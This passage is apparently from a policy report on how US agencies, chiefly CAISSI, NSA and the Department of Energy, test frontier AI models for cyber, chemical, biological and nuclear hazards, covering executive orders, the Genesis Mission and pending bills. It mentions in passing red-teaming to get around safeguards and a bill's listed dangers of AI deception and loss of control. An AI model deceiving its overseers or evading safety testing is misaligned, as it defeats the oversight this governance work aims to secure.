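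Several of the terms would have helped in the Heron example. Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, so its testers are less likely to mistake a refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators "from across government" may take part, which could mean DOE's laboratories don't have to negotiate separately with each company. But most laboratory staff work for contractors, and NIST didn't explain whether they count as government evaluators.

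NIST didn't break down the 40 evaluations by hazard, so it's unclear how many, if any, were nuclear tests. It also didn't say whether DOE staff had worked on any of them.

On 29 September, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official settings as far as the law permits, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. By 12 October, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of the order. There is no sign that the renaming changed its duties.

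An Associated Press story on HeadTopics, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that the government hired and fired a CAISSI director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and NIST's head now also serves as acting director. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Paying participants in a biology trial with 640 novices would alone take almost a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget. CAISSI therefore depends on other agencies and companies for expensive tests. For example, it released the chemistry benchmark DualChem with Scale AI.

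The White House has meanwhile taken more direct control of the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. This matters to DOE because its 2024 agreement relies on Commerce to negotiate access to models for both departments. If CAISSI's leaders now take instructions from the White House, that agreement may no longer determine whose tests a company's model undergoes.

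NIST has other evaluation projects that DOE could join. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST relaunched an outside consortium in May 2026 with six task groups, and that it had grown to about 280 members. One group works on chemical and biological security. FedScoop found no public record of what the consortium had accomplished since 2024, so membership alone would be weak evidence that a laboratory was doing any testing.

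### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on the cyber risks of advanced AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models:

- the Treasury;
- the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, acting through NSA;
- Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

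The director of the NSA decides, after consulting several other officials, when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

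The order does not mention DOE or the Secretary of Energy. Commerce has a consulting role through NIST, but DOE could take part in the testing only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". The omission is odder in the passage on getting cyber defense tools to critical infrastructure, which mentions local utilities but gives the job to Homeland Security, even though DOE is the agency responsible for the energy sector.

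The order doesn't mention nuclear, chemical or biological hazards either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety toward AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Leaving DOE out of an order about hacking is defensible, since NSA knows more about hacking, but no similar public order covers the hazards DOE understands better.

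Suppose a company finishes a model that is mediocre at hacking but better than any other at planning chemical syntheses. NSA finds that it falls below the cyber threshold, so the 30 days of access don't apply. CAISSI may still see the model if it has an agreement with the company. If it doesn't, the company can release the model without any government chemist examining it. Biden's order at least required DOE to have a chemistry test ready.

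The framework may be broader than the order, and could conceivably include nuclear tests and a role for DOE. The White House said on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that it had finished the framework. It kept the document confidential and did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

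The Congressional Research Service found other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing appropriations, and it leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. DOE could do some of that work, because it has classified computers and NSA is free to ask for them.

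Companies may also not feel free to refuse a voluntary test after seeing the administration act against a competitor. The same analysts mention that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### The Genesis Mission

DOE's largest AI assignment is the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use AI for scientific research. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363*, signed on 24 November 2025, launched the mission and put the Secretary of Energy in charge of carrying it out within the department. The Secretary must combine DOE's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers are to use it to train foundation models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

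| Due | What the Secretary of Energy had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more with suitable cybersecurity |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories that AI could direct |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
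| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Report to the President |

The order requires DOE to run the platform in line with rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. DOE must also set strict standards for outsiders who use its data, models and computers, and vet everyone who asks for access. These security duties protect the platform from thieves and spies, but they would do little about an approved user who got a dangerous answer from one of its models.

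The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section is about evaluating the program. The yearly report must cover the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. The Secretary doesn't have to report whether any model can produce hazardous outputs, and nothing in the order requires DOE to check.

This gap is surprising because the priority fields include biotechnology and nuclear fission. A model trained on good biological data and connected to a robotic laboratory might make up for the lack of hands-on skill that held back the novices at Los Alamos. While section 4.1(b) was in force, DOE would have needed tools suited to models like these, including its own. DOE can still choose to test its own models, which would be easier than testing a company's because DOE already has the weights.

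The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In December 2025, DOE signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), published on 8 October, reports a total of 297 projects in the first year. The program also includes some testing work through Mjölnir, the testbed for energy-sector models.

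### October to December 2026

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Its charter covers biosecurity and risks to energy infrastructure and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The newspaper names the vice president and the defense secretary among the members but not the energy secretary. Its list may be incomplete, and the force can consult DOE even if the energy secretary is not a member.

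Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that Clayton's appointment strengthens the intelligence agencies, which had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. DOE could still help test models for nuclear risks, since Clayton's staff would have to find nuclear weapons experts and could turn to DOE for them.

Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that DOE officials spoke publicly in November about using AI to find weak points in the electricity grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. This is useful defensive work, but it doesn't test whether a model endangers the grid.

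The table shows how the work was divided at the end of the year, as far as public documents reveal it.

| Body | Its part in testing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Tests companies' models before and after release, and is their main contact in government | Agreements with companies, AI Action Plan |
| NSA | Decides which models pass the cyber threshold | Executive Order 14409 |
| NNSA | Leads nuclear and radiological tests on paper, but its current testing is unknown | 2024 agreement with Commerce |
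| CESER and Livermore | Run testbeds for AI in the energy sector | DOE's own programs |
| Super Intelligence Force | Recommends policy | Presidential announcement |

Classified chemical and biological tests still have no publicly assigned lead.

### Bills that would give DOE a duty

Two pairs of senators have tried to put DOE's role in a statute.

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act in July 2024. As introduced, the bill cited section 4.1(b) and repeated most of that section's list of hazards. It would have directed DOE to research and deploy AI against biological and chemical threats and threats to critical infrastructure, energy security and nuclear nonproliferation. DOE would also have had to run a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, in consultation with Commerce, NSA and others.

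The bill was mainly about building AI, and evaluation was only one part of it. It would have created at least eight research centers at the national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year. Together they would have received at least $240 million, a tenth of the bill's yearly total. The bill also defined a testbed more loosely than the order did, as any platform or facility for testing new technology, without the order's requirement for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable" testing.

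The Senate energy committee replaced the whole text in November 2024, but the bill went no further. A House bill with a similar name, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have rewritten the part of a 2021 defense law that covers DOE's AI research. It didn't become law either.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is much tougher. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would give DOE 90 days to set up a program for testing any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, if the Secretary of Energy asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

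| | Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Build AI for DOE's missions, and evaluate its risks | Test the most powerful models |
| Dangers covered | Most of the hazards in section 4.1(b), among other risks | Loss of control, deception, use as a weapon by enemies, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs |
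| Developers' duties | Few or none, since it applied mainly to the government | Take part, and hand over material on request |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year for five years, if Congress appropriated it | None |
| Outcome | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would solve DOE's access problem, since developers could no longer refuse a test. It would require red teams to have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and to use methods that match or exceed those people are likely to use to get around a model's safeguards. DOE would also arrange classified tests by independent outsiders where feasible, and give each developer a formal report on the risks it found.

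However, the bill sets no passing score. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what DOE asks for, so it could do badly on every test and still release the model legally. The bill also doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for the results. The sponsors presumably meant to leave stronger measures to Congress, because DOE would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight and would have to consider options including licensing and even nationalization. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

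The size threshold is another weakness, because a specialist biology model could stay far below 10^26 and escape testing. Biden's order had a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by enacting a joint resolution.

DOE would also struggle to test for every danger on the list. Its laboratories can judge a model's answer about a weapon, but nobody has a standard test for whether a language model will cause "a significant erosion" of healthy labor markets. Without new money, DOE would have to take staff from other programs to try to develop one.

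Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, also points out the lack of funding. It mainly objects that mandatory disclosure with penalties amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That description seems fair, but the bill's supporters might not mind, since one of the bill's stated purposes is to prepare for federal oversight.

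The bill went to the Senate commerce committee the day its sponsors introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

No 2026 bill appears to propose a testing program at DOE. The Congressional Research Service's summary of a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, covers security testing of frontier models but doesn't mention DOE. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems.

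The prospects for some kind of AI law have improved. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The House also has a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. But incoming committee leaders were already defending their jurisdictions against a proposed panel on AI, and a testing program at DOE would raise the same dispute over jurisdiction. Manchin and Murkowski's bill went to the energy committee, and Hawley and Blumenthal's went to the commerce committee.

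### Who should lead

The main argument for having DOE test models is that it already has what a tester needs. In *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), from Sen. Lisa Murkowski's office, the sponsors presented their bill as a way to use the department's existing laboratories and workforce. Hawley and Blumenthal went further and chose DOE to test for every danger in their bill, including several unrelated to energy or weapons.

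The best objection to DOE testing models is that it also wants AI to succeed. Google is one of its partners in Genesis, so DOE would be testing models from a company whose help it needs. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the safety work to a separate commission. The comparison applies less to NNSA, which is semi-autonomous and has its own reasons to worry about nuclear weapons spreading, than to a general testing program under the officials who run Genesis.

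Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May 2026, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. CAISI is part of NIST, which has long experience of measurement and doesn't make weapons or regulate anyone. NIST has also done more model testing in public than any other agency, with over 40 evaluations, and it has agreements with most of the leading American developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence in the center's favor, although a company may simply prefer a tester that can't punish it.

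CAISSI's independence is now in doubt. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organization, said she hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could do the work. Others think being closer to the president would give the center more influence and perhaps a bigger budget. They may be right about the budget, but even with more money, the center will be hard to trust if it publishes nothing.

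**NSA.** The White House chose NSA for the cyber tests. NSA's staff know classified methods of attack that a civilian tester would never have seen. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities and potential abuse sooner. This supports having NSA lead the cyber tests, but not chemical or biological ones, where it has no comparable expertise.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the director of NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. NSA also breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, so it would find a model that is very good at hacking both alarming and useful. It might be slow to tell a developer about an ability it hoped to use.

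Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. She suggests four centers, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

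Liu concedes that another step would take time and money but thinks both are manageable. A larger problem with her plan is that the centers depend on the Pentagon for their contracts, and NSA is part of the Pentagon. The centers would be independent of OpenAI and Google but might be less willing to tell NSA that its threshold was wrong.

None of the four federally funded research centers on Liu's list belongs to DOE, but most of DOE's laboratories are also such centers. A DOE laboratory could check NSA's cyber benchmarks without depending on the Pentagon for most of its budget. Los Alamos would be an awkward choice because it relies on OpenAI's models for its own research, but Oak Ridge, where researchers already study attacks on AI, might do it well.

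The same criticism applies to DOE's tests of AI models for nuclear risks, since NNSA writes the questions and grades the answers. If a second weapons laboratory repeated the tests, CAISI could confirm that both laboratories had tested the same version of the model.
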